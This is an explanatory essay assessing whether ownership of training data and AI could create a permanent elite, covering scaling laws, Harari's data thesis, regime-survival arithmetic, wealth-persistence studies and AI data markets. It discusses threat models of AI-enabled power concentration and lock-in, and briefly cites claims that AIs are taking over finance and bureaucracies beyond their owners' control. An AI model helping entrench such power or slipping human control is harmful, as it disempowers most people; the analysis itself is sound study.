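# Could control over training data and AI create a permanent elite?

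## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a small number of people could use it to gain power that lasts for generations and that nobody else can take from them. In one common version of the argument, whoever owns the data that AI systems learn from comes to own the best systems, and then no longer needs other people's work. Strikes lose their force, governments come to depend on the owners for revenue, and voters who want the wealth shared have little left to bargain with. Some also claim that only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would end the owners' power.

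"Elite" here means a small group that can secure the outcomes it wants over the resistance of most other people. This follows the definition of power that Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. The group could be the shareholders of a few companies, or a president and his circle. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei, who heads one of the leading AI companies, himself dislikes how suddenly and accidentally power has become concentrated in his field.

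### What the terms mean

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. **Training data** is the material it learns from. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, describes the data developers use. They start with very large amounts of text, now close to the entire internet, including transcripts of YouTube videos. A model trained only on this text will produce propaganda and abuse as readily as anything else, so paid workers, some of them in Kenya and Venezuela, read its answers and flag the harmful ones, and further training steers the model toward answers that people rate well. Developers also train models on problems with known solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming.

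The **data pipeline** is the process that gathers, licenses, commissions, filters and generates this material and feeds it to a model. A company might copy web pages and remove the spam, license a newspaper's archive, hire doctors to grade medical answers, and use an older model to generate exercises for a newer one. It would own almost none of the text it started with, but it would control the pipeline. "Owning the data" can mean owning the text or controlling the pipeline, and one is harder for a rival to match than the other.

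**Compute** is the chips and data centers used to train and run AI. Kasy notes that OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and spent much of it on compute.

**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model. Kasy estimates that large language models have around 100 billion of them. Stored at two bytes each, which is common, they take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model, whether the developer published the weights or a thief copied them.

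Data and compute both improve a model, and researchers have measured by how much. Kasy cites a formula that a Google DeepMind team fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of data or compute can lower, because language is partly unpredictable. Doubling the text shrinks the last term by about 18% and doesn't change the other two. More data therefore improves the model, but each doubling improves it less than the one before.

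**AGI** (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human worker. With suitable robots, it could replace accountants, plumbers and their managers. The definition includes cost because an employer would keep a nurse if a machine that did the same job cost ten times as much.

Many people use the term "AGI" to mean much less. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Huang had been more specific earlier. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents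 building a company like Nvidia at zero. Academic usage varies too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, requires only that the leading models match any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which leaves out manual work. AGI may have arrived in one of these senses while most people still have jobs that no machine can do for the same money, but the argument about a permanent elite depends on those jobs disappearing.

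**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and research. For example, it might plan a military campaign better than any general staff, using reasoning the staff could no longer check. The claim that only superintelligence would unseat the elite assumes that the elite rules for some time between AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence follows AGI within months, the elite would have hardly any time to establish a dynasty.

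### Where the data version comes from

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari did much to popularize the idea that data will determine who rules. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, published in the October issue of *The Atlantic*, Harari (2018) described politics as a struggle over the most important asset of the time. That asset was land in ancient times, but machines and factories became more important in the modern era. He predicted that data would eclipse both in the twenty-first century, and argued that societies would have to regulate its ownership to keep a small elite from ending up with all wealth and power.

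Harari argued that machine learning works better with more information, so a database that holds everything about a billion people will yield better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial records on a million. A government that made all its citizens hand over their DNA and medical files would gain an advantage in medical research. Central control of information was a handicap for the Soviet Union because nobody could process it all in one place, but AI might make such control an advantage. Automation could also produce a "useless class" by 2050, whose members might lose their political power along with their economic value. Harari feared AI because it would "probably always obey its human masters", not because he expected it to rebel.

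He also saw that data can be in many places at once, and that anyone who gets hold of it can make as many copies as they like. ITEGA's *Ownership learning how to regulate data is a key political issue* (2019) reports a radio interview in which he contrasted data with a field, which its owner can fence and guard. Harari thought this difference would make data hard to regulate, but it is also a problem for his prediction. Land could support an aristocracy because a family that held a field could keep every other family off it, whereas a data hoard stops being an advantage once a rival has copied it. In his own article, Harari even admired AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess without learning from any human games.

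Harari worried mostly about personal data, such as a person's DNA, movements, purchases and moods. Holding such records gives a company or a state power over the people they describe. Most of the text that trains a language model, however, is public writing, which is valuable because it makes the model more capable in general. An argument about surveillance therefore does not necessarily apply to the question of who will build the best AI, although writers often conflate the two.

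Harari returned to the theme in his 2024 book *Nexus*. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he compares control of data to the railroads and steamships that carried nineteenth-century colonialism, and foresees a "data colonialism". By 2026 his emphasis had changed. Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI* summarizes an interview with *The Economist* in which he said that within ten years people may understand the financial system about as well as cows and chickens do now. According to Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he told another interviewer that AIs are taking over finance and the bureaucracies. If so, the AIs' human owners may lose control along with everyone else, which fits poorly with his 2018 account of obedient machines.

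Writers on AI risk extended this worry to other resources besides data. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warned of an "extreme, and perhaps irreversible concentration of power". They observed that AI systems need data centers, computing power and "big data", and that few people control much of any of these. They argued that small groups could combine that control with surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons to entrench their rule.

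*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, goes further and calls the current concentration in AI infrastructure "nearly impossible to reverse once established". It gives two reasons. Only a handful of companies can pay to train the largest models, and more data makes better models, which attract more users, who generate more data. The cost is already a barrier, and the loop could make the lead grow, but whether the loop outweighs copying and the diminishing returns in the formula above is an empirical question. "Nearly impossible" is also a strong phrase, because no one has yet tried to reverse the concentration.

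Kasy gives the most careful recent version of the argument about data. He calls data, compute, expertise and energy the "means of prediction", and holds that whoever controls them decides which goals AI systems pursue. He proposes institutions such as assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to help set those goals, and thinks an oligarchy served by AI will follow if nobody builds them.

Other recent accounts give data almost no role. Stead and Hobbs list unequal access to AI software and to hardware among the ways a few actors could gain extreme power, but they don't list ownership of data as a separate route. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, starts from the automation of work. An essay with the same title on the forum LessWrong assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want and derives the danger from that alone, because operators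 who can replace people no longer have to answer to them.

### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Control over training data gives a lasting advantage. Rivals cannot make up the difference by copying, buying or generating data of their own.
2. Control over AI systems is concentrated and stays so. A few companies or governments run the most capable systems, and nobody catches up with them.
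3. After automation, income follows ownership, and ownership passes to heirs. With wages gone or negligible, a family's income depends on what it owns.
4. People whose work nobody needs lose political power. Governments and armies that can do without them have less reason to listen to them.
5. The usual ways of removing an elite stop working. These include elections, strikes, revolts, coups, foreign rivals and the death of a ruler.
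6. Only superintelligence would end the arrangement.

The premise about data (1) matters only as a reason to believe the premise about control of AI systems (2). Scarce chips, the cost of data centers, secret methods or a government license could also each keep AI in a few hands. So even if training data turned out to be cheap and plentiful, the conclusion would still hold as long as control of the systems stayed concentrated for another reason. But if many independent groups can run equally good AI, even a monopoly on some valuable archive will not produce a ruling class.

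Concentrated control matters less to the premises about income (3) and political power (4), which both depend on AGI, or something close to it. Carvalho says in a footnote that the market power of the AI companies depends on how hard it is to catch up with them, but that the breakdown of democratic institutions, once elites no longer need workers or soldiers, does not. If there were fifty competing AI firms with shares spread across a tenth of the population, wages could still collapse and the other nine tenths could still lose their leverage, since both effects depend on automation. But there would be no small group at the top, because how few people rule depends on how concentrated control is.

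The claim that an elite becomes impossible to remove (5) draws on both. Strikes and tax revolts fail if nobody needs people's work or taxes, and coups and mutinies fail if obedient machines do the policing. Harari assumes this obedience, but an elite whose AI systems served someone else, or nobody, could lose all its power at once.

There is also a dispute about who the elite would be. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a blog essay, argues that the rich have less political power than people suppose, and that a state with its own AI would have no use for them and would expropriate them. *Against the permanent underclass* accepts that returns on capital may rise steeply and that an unhappy underclass may appear for a time, but questions how the capitalists could stabilize such a society with themselves on top. Both essays dispute that wealth would lead to secure rule, and the premise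 about inheritance (3) does not show that it would. If the state expropriated the owners, however, whoever commanded the state would still be an elite.

The last premise (6) combines two claims: that superintelligence would end the elite's rule, and that nothing else would. Permanence depends on the second, because the elite's rule would not be permanent if a later generation of voters, a rival power or a quarrel among the heirs could end it. If the first is false, people outside the elite might be no better off. 80,000 Hours, for instance, describes a scenario in which leading AI projects run millions of superintelligent systems under the control of a tiny number of people. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives early and gives those people their power.

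## What would make an elite permanent, and how long elites have lasted

A "permanent elite" can mean at least four things:

- The same families stay on top. The great-grandchildren of today's AI billionaires are still among the richest people in the world.
- The same class stays on top, but its members change. A small group always owns much of the wealth, and in each generation some families enter it and others drop out.
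- The same ruler or regime stays in power. One party, for example, governs for three hundred years under leaders from unrelated families.
- The same rules stay in force. A constitution might give votes only to shareholders, whoever the shareholders happen to be.

An elite can last as a class even if the families in it change. *The Gilded Age and Beyond* (Kalsi and Ward, 2025) cites estimates that the richest 1% of Americans held 48.7% of the country's wealth in 1929 and 34.9% in 2022. A very rich class existed in both years, but the same families didn't necessarily belong to it.

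The premise about inheritance (3) concerns families, but the premises about lost political power (4) and the failure of the usual ways to remove an elite (5) could hold even if different families became rich over time. People outside the elite would have no more say over a changing group of owners than over a fixed one.

### Lock-in and extreme power concentration

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines **lock-in** as a change from notable uncertainty about a feature of the long-run future to much less uncertainty. Suppose that in 2040 a country could plausibly be a democracy, a monarchy or a one-party state in 3040. If a coup in 2041 makes it almost certain that the country will be a one-party state in 3040, its form of government has locked in.

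The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used the word for a situation in which key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because its meaning depends on who is supposed to make the change and what options they have. If a state's AI officials have the authority to rewrite the constitution but have been trained never to use it, change is clearly improbable, but it is unclear whether it is "impossible". They admit that a drawback of their own definition is that it does not distinguish a ruler's rash decision to freeze his opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to new arguments.

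Lock-in does not require an elite, since human extinction would also count. It can be good, as when a society secures basic rights for a very long time. It can also have exceptions, as with a dictatorship that might be stable against everything except the dictator changing their mind.

Stead and Hobbs define a narrower outcome, extreme AI-driven power concentration, by three conditions. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grew rich from AI but left other people's rights and incomes intact would not have disempowered a majority. A dictator who used AI to spy on his citizens for five years and then lost a war would have disempowered a majority, but his rule would not have become entrenched.

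Ordinary inequality does not meet this definition. In a country where the top 1% own a third of the wealth, everyone else may still be able to vote, strike, change jobs and raise taxes on the rich. Ordinary monopoly doesn't meet it either. Stead and Hobbs note that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's customers may pay too much, but a rival can design a better chip, and a government can regulate the company or break it up. Nvidia's position would become extreme if it could use its chips to dictate terms to governments and stop anyone from competing. Inequality and repression can do great harm without being that extreme, and Stead and Hobbs say both already cause deaths.

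Neither definition requires change to be strictly impossible. An elite's rule could be **practically irreversible**, meaning that people could still undo it in principle, but doing so would be so unlikely or require so much sacrifice that nobody could plan on it.

### How yearly risk adds up

A regime's likely lifespan depends on its chance of falling each year. If that chance is always p, the regime's chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t.

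| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Time until the odds of survival drop to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 1 in 600 million | 34 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 690 years |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 690,000 years |

A regime with a 2% risk of ending each year would seem secure to people living under it, but it would probably be gone within two generations. At 0.1%, most people born under the regime would die under it, as would their children. That is long enough to count as permanent in the political argument about an elite. *AGI and Lock-in* is about institutions that last for millions of years, which would require a yearly risk below one in a million.

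A regime's risk of falling changes over time, and nobody knows a new regime's risk in advance. Suppose an observer thinks a regime's yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. The chance of lasting a century is about 13% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower, so the observer should put the overall chance at about 52%. If the regime does last a century, the observer should become about 87% confident that the lower figure was right, because a regime with the higher risk would probably have fallen. Survival is therefore evidence of stability, but it comes too late for anyone who wanted to prevent the regime from becoming stable.

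Finnveden and colleagues list several reasons why past governments fell. Foreigners defeated some of them, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which had existed for about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Generals and revolutionaries overthrew other governments from within. New technology sometimes spread new values, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

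Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. It isn't clear how much this matters. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. But Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if people did not age. Both can be true, since coups and revolts may remove most dictators before old age does, while in a stable one-party state the leader's death may be the main opportunity for change.

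### How much of its advantage a family keeps

For families, the corresponding number is the share of an advantage that parents pass on to their children. Economists usually measure it on a logarithmic scale, where a family with 16 times the average wealth is four doublings above the average. If its children keep 75% of that advantage, they will have 8 times the average, which is three doublings above it. If every generation passes on the same share b, a family that starts at 16 times the average will typically have 16^(b^n) times the average after n generations.

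| Generation | 40% passed on | 75% passed on | 85% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3.0 times average | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Grandchildren | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Great-grandchildren | 1.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 1.07 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

If a family passes on 40% of its advantage each generation, hardly anything remains of the fortune after four generations. At 75%, the descendants are comfortable but no longer an elite. A family would have to pass on 99% each time to remain almost ten times richer than average after twenty generations, or roughly 600 years. These are typical results, and individual families would do better or worse depending on luck.

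The 40% figure comes from the lower end of the usual estimates for the United States. *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (Torche and Corvalan, 2016) puts those estimates at 0.4 to 0.6 when researchers average parents' incomes over several years. Estimates based on a single year's income are only about 0.2, because one unusually good or bad year hides a family's normal position. These numbers describe income, so the table applies them to wealth only as an illustration.

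The higher figures come from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who thinks ordinary studies greatly understate how long status lasts. In his 2014 book *The Son Also Rises*, he traced unusual surnames through records of occupations, schooling and wealth in several countries, and proposed a nearly universal persistence rate of 0.75. *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness*, a review of research on inequality, reports that families with Norman surnames were heavily overrepresented at Oxford and Cambridge in the twelfth century and still slightly overrepresented in the late twentieth.

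Clark later also used family trees, comparing relatives as distant as fourth cousins among 422,374 people born in England between 1600 and 2022 (*The inheritance of social status*, 2023). With each step outward in the family tree, the correlation in their status shrank to about 0.79 of its previous size. For wealth at death, the figure was 0.84 for people born between 1780 and 1859 and 0.86 for those born between 1860 and 1919. Clark found no sign that public schooling or the welfare state had changed the underlying rate of persistence, and argued that the pattern resembles genetic inheritance among people who marry partners of similar status.

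### Why surname studies may exaggerate

Researchers use names because many old records do not link parents directly to their children, as Santavirta and Stuhler (2024) explain in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*. But the average income of everyone called Darcy is different from the income of one Mr. Darcy. Torche and Corvalan show that overall persistence is a weighted average:

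overall persistence = (share of variation within groups × persistence within groups) + (share of variation between groups × persistence between groups)

Suppose 95% of income differences are between people with the same surname, and only 5% are between surnames. If persistence is 0.4 within surnames and 0.75 between them, overall persistence is about 0.42. Clark's high number can therefore be correct for surnames while most individual families rise and fall much faster. The gap between surnames may also have causes other than family ability. If a surname is common in an ethnic group that suffers discrimination, for instance, the discrimination will keep the surname's average income low in every generation.

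Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Clark's data from England in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*. They objected that parents pass on money, houses, knowledge and connections along with genes, so the pattern cannot show which of these matters. A man's occupational status was strongly correlated with his father's wealth (0.72 for men born between 1780 and 1859). They also found that Clark had counted many people repeatedly. In one sample, his 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins came from only 1,878 people. When they used one pair for each surname, the correlations between parents and children generally fell over time.

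This reanalysis undermines Clark's claim that social policy makes no difference, and leaves open why status persists. But it does not show that status disappears quickly, since distant cousins resembled each other even more after the correction for repeated counting than in Clark's original figures.

Another surname study, Barone and Mocetti's *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (2021), tested whether people in Florence who shared surnames with the rich families of 1427 were richer than others in 2011. Barone and Mocetti used a 1427 tax survey that recorded the occupations and property of about 10,000 families. They matched the surnames with Florentine tax records from 2011 and found about 800 surnames in both, belonging to some 52,000 taxpayers in 2011.

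Descendants of families that earned more in 1427 earned slightly more themselves. The elasticity of earnings was about 0.04, which means that people whose ancestors earned 1% more tended to earn about 0.04% more. People descended from a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more than people descended from a family at the 10th percentile. The same comparison for wealth gave a difference of 12%. Descendants of lawyers, bankers, doctors and goldsmiths were also more likely than other people to be in those professions.

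Barone and Mocetti could not trace family trees, so they count an unrelated migrant with a Florentine surname as a descendant. Such errors usually make persistence look weaker than it is. Their data omit families that died out or left the city, which could bias the result in either direction, although those families were about as rich in 1427 as the others. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, because fewer than 1% of a million random shuffles of the surnames produced one as strong.

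Barone and Mocetti found that 4% of the advantage was left after twenty generations, far more than the roughly one millionth that would remain if each generation had passed on half. They suggest that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is today, and that grandparents and other ancestors may affect their descendants in ways other than through the parents. But a 5% difference in earnings does not give anyone the power to rule, so an advantage can last for centuries without preserving an elite.

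### Turnover among the richest

Average persistence may be a poor guide to the very top, where a few fortunes are hundreds or thousands of times larger than most people's. Kalsi and Ward studied this group by linking American census records from 1850 to 1940. Their largest sample followed about 85 million people over ten-year periods, and another linked nearly 15 million people to their grandparents. They measured wealth by the value of people's real estate and personal property. The census did not record property values between 1870 and 1930, so they also used whether people had several live-in servants.

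Researchers found that 72% of people in the richest 1% were no longer in it ten years later. Of the people whose grandfather had been in the richest 1%, 93% were not in it themselves. Of those with a grandfather in the richest 1% on each side of the family, 86% were not.

A rich grandfather was still a great advantage, since the 7% of grandchildren who reached the top 1% were about seven times as many as chance would produce. The advantage rose steeply with the size of the fortune. Among the grandchildren of men in the top 0.1%, 13.5% reached the top 1%, compared with 4% of the grandchildren of men at the 98th percentile.

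Mistakes in old property records make turnover look higher than it was, since a family can seem to have left the elite because a clerk left out a zero. Servants are easier to count, but 71% of households with several live-in servants no longer had them at the next census. Kalsi and Ward also point to much better modern data from Norway, where only about 17% of the top 1% were still in the top 1% decades later.

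Forbes magazine's lists of the 400 richest Americans show similarly high turnover among much larger fortunes. About a tenth of the members drop off each year, and only a fifth of the people on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list. But between 1985 and 2020, fewer new families entered the highest ranks and the order among the richest dynasties became more stable, so turnover can slow even without AGI.

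### When elites lose their fortunes

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have mostly come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. If so, an elite that could prevent or survive these disasters would have little to fear from slower, more peaceful change. But a disaster that narrows the gap between rich and poor doesn't necessarily change who is rich.

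The American Civil War is a good test of whether an elite can survive a large loss of wealth. In 1860, enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the South, and emancipation wiped out this wealth without compensating the owners. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) reports that between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile. A household at the 90th percentile had 14 times as much wealth as the median household before the war and 10 times as much by 1870.

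To see whether the slaveholders' families recovered, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves had lost more by 1870, but their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900 and their grandsons had completely caught up by 1940. The sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less, and these connections probably helped them enter business and the professions. Inherited skill seems a weaker explanation, because the families in the comparison had been equally successful before the war.

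The recovery was measured against other wealthy white Southerners, who had also lost a great deal. When Ager and colleagues compared Southerners with equally wealthy Northerners, about a quarter of the fathers' losses still showed in the sons' position in 1900, and about a tenth in the grandsons' in 1940. Most of the planters also kept their land, because plans to redistribute it had failed by 1866. An elite that also lost its land might have recovered more slowly.

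China's revolutionaries did take the elite's land. Kalsi and Ward cite a study by Alesina and colleagues (2020) on the grandchildren of China's pre-revolution elite, along with the work on slaveholders, as evidence that elites recover even from revolution and war. They explain that this is compatible with their own finding of high turnover because the recovery studies measure whether an elite's descendants do better than average or belong to the top quarter, while their own measure is whether descendants are in the top 1%. A dispossessed family may well recover enough to send its grandchildren to university, but it rarely rejoins the ruling group.

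### How AGI could change these patterns

All these families lived in economies that needed human work, and much of their recovery depended on it. The slaveholders' grandsons, for example, regained their position partly through white-collar jobs. If machines could do every job as cheaply as people, neither a dispossessed elite nor anyone else could rise through work. Kalsi and Ward suggest that great fortunes often fade because heirs lack the founder's business talent or luck, or because they spend the money or give it away. An heir with a competent AI adviser might not need the talent, but could still spend the money or divide it among several children. Past persistence rates would probably be too low for such an economy, but the size of the difference cannot be estimated from historical data.

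Some of Scheidel's levelers would also work differently. Plague reduced inequality in medieval Europe largely because it killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages. After full automation, a plague would leave the machines running and give the survivors no such bargaining power. But a war between two states with AI could still destroy data centers and bring down a government.

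The record of fallen regimes is even harder to apply to a regime run with AI. Every past ruler depended on human soldiers and officials, and none governed the whole world, so outsiders could always invade or set a different example. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove most of the old causes of collapse. If they are right, 2% would be far too high an estimate of the yearly risk of collapse for a regime with obedient machines. But nobody has observed such a regime, and new causes of collapse may replace the old ones, so we cannot assume the risk would be as low as 0.1%.

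Even a very long history would not prove that a regime is permanent. A regime with a 0.3% risk of falling each year has about a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, so surviving that long would be only fairly good evidence that its yearly risk was lower. Claims that a regime could last millions of years therefore have to rest on arguments about how it works, such as whether its machines would stay loyal and whether outsiders could build their own.

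## Whether owning training data gives a lasting advantage

Rivals can match some kinds of training data much more easily than others, so the premise about data (1) could be true of hospital records but false of web pages.

### What goes into a model in 2026

Public web text is the largest part of AI training data. No single company owns it, and the nonprofit Common Crawl copies billions of pages and gives them away. *Who sets the consent signal* (Lawenda, 2026) describes Common Crawl as the main source of web data for training AI models. A new company can download the same pages as its established rivals, and pays mainly for the engineers and computers that filter out spam and duplicates.

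Websites have started asking AI companies not to copy their pages, though. They do this with robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) to stay away. In April 2023 hardly any sites used it to turn away AI companies' crawlers. A year later, according to *terms.txt* (2026), such requests covered more than 5% of the text in several large training collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. AnswerIndex, in its *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), checked the 10,000 most popular websites in November 2026 and could read the file on 6,368 of them. Of those, 16.8% asked OpenAI's training crawler to stay away, and 17.8% asked Common Crawl's.

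Ordinary sites opt out of AI training far less often. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in five countries and found opt-out rates from 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (the Czech Republic). The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because his lists came from Common Crawl, which misses the sites that block it. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from the default settings of e-commerce platforms and hosting companies rather than from decisions by site owners, so a few such companies could opt many sites out, or back in, at once.

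The sites that block AI crawlers also tend to be the better ones. Lawenda cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A company that starts crawling today will therefore collect somewhat worse data than one that started in 2020, although it can still download Common Crawl's old copies of the web.

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to request that crawlers stay off certain pages, but crawlers can ignore it. Search Engine Journal reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that, on European sites, about 15% of the AI programs that fetch pages to answer users' questions reached pages that the owners had put off limits. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of the web, can block crawlers. Since September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers by default on new customers'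 pages that carry ads.

Google is harder for websites to block than other AI companies because it uses one crawler for both search and AI. This makes it difficult for a site to keep its text away from Google's AI and still appear in Google's search results. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimate in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google can reach about twice as much content as other leading AI companies. They work for Cloudflare, which sells blocking tools and wants Google to separate its crawlers. If their estimate is roughly right, Google has an advantage that an AI company without a dominant search engine cannot buy.

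Publishers control the archives behind their paywalls, and some sell access to the same archive more than once. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, already had a five-year deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million when it signed another with Meta for up to $50 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Meta may use the archives for training. Smaller AI companies can buy access too. The French company Mistral has a deal with the news agency AFP that gives its chatbot access to 2,300 stories a day in six languages, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

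An exclusive license would keep rivals out, but if five AI companies were each willing to pay $50 million a year for an archive, the publisher would want at least $250 million a year to license it to only one. Buyers are also becoming less interested in training. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 licensing deals, said in *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that it is now the emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals. Buyers increasingly pay for articles that a chatbot can look up when it answers a question. Fresh news makes a chatbot more useful for a short time, so it gives the chatbot's owner little lasting advantage.

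Records of user conversations are more private. When people rephrase a question, correct a mistake or give up, they show a chatbot's owner where it fails. The owner collects these records by running the service and has little reason to sell them to a competitor, so a rival has to attract its own users. It may not need many in a narrow field. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming tools, to train existing models further and make them competitive without a big lab's resources.

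AI companies also pay experts such as lawyers, doctors and scientists to write difficult questions, grade the model's answers and explain what a good answer would contain. Investors and insiders roughly estimate that AI labs spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, with most of the money coming from about five companies, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article on this industry. A university or a small start-up could not match that. But the suppliers will work for anyone who can pay. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article on the company's finances. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, including newcomers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

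In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), wrote that developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies now use what his firm built for the leading labs. He was announcing a new investment round and had reason to make the market sound large, but a supplier that wants more customers has little reason to protect any one customer's monopoly. A lab may keep the examples it paid for, but a rival can hire the same doctors to write similar ones.

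Practice environments are a newer kind of training material. An environment might be a copy of an accounting program in which a model has to close a company's books, and a second program that checks whether the totals are right. The model tries thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever led to correct results. The research group Epoch AI found that specialized start-ups build many of these environments, as do older data firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A rival can commission a similar accounting program as easily as the leading AI company can, but it also needs enough compute to run all the attempts.

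Finally, models generate training data for other models. They rewrite textbooks in simpler words, invent exercises, and produce many solutions to a problem so that a program can keep the correct ones. This again mainly takes compute. The company with the best model can generate the best data, but if it sells access to the model, its competitors can collect the model's answers as training data too.

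### The loop between users and data

Grey and Segerie describe a loop in which more users yield more data and better models. If this loop is strong enough, a small early lead could become impossible to overcome.

*Data-enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms whose products learn from customer data, and distinguishes two kinds of learning. A translation program that learns from one customer's correction can improve for everybody, which helps the firm with the most customers. An assistant that learns one customer's diet and family birthdays improves only for her, but this gives her a reason to stay even if a competitor's product is equally good. How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly additional data stops being useful. An earlier *Harvard Business Review* article by Hagiu and Wright compares thermostats with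 cars. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so a new manufacturer can soon match an established one. A driver-assistance system keeps learning from rare situations on the road, so the maker with the most cars can stay ahead for much longer.

For a lead in user data to keep growing by itself, users must also respond strongly to small improvements in the model. Under the 2022 formula that Kasy cites, 10% more data lowers the data-related part of a model's error by about 2.6%. If user data works similarly, that improvement would have to attract at least 10% more users. Otherwise each round of new users and data adds less than the one before, and the lead levels off.

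Web search is the best place to look for such a loop, because Google has had far more users than its competitors for two decades. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, by Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, varied the amount of past search data a small search engine could use while keeping its algorithm the same. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's non-personalized results. It fell behind mainly on unusual searches, where it had few earlier users to learn from.

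Other studies found smaller effects. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little sign that results became less accurate when search engines, under pressure from European regulators, shortened the time they kept users' records. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid Google users to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third of them chose to keep using it afterward. The researchers estimated that giving Microsoft Google's records of searches and clicks would have only a limited effect on market shares. So more data does improve search, especially for rare requests, but Google also keeps many users because they have never tried anything else or don't bother to change a default setting.

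It isn't obvious what these results imply for chatbots. People ask chatbots many unusual questions, which favors the company with the most users. But a language model can often answer a question no user has asked before because it has learned from other text, whereas a record of clicks helps mostly with searches that people repeat.

The history of chatbots so far counts against a strong loop. ChatGPT had an enormous early lead in users, but most major technology companies had caught up by 2024, as Brodsky reports in *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, an interview with the journalist Karen Hao. Hao said that OpenAI no longer had "a monopoly on good models". Several of the companies that caught up, such as Google and Meta, were already rich and had billions of users of other products, so catching up might have been harder for a newcomer without those resources.

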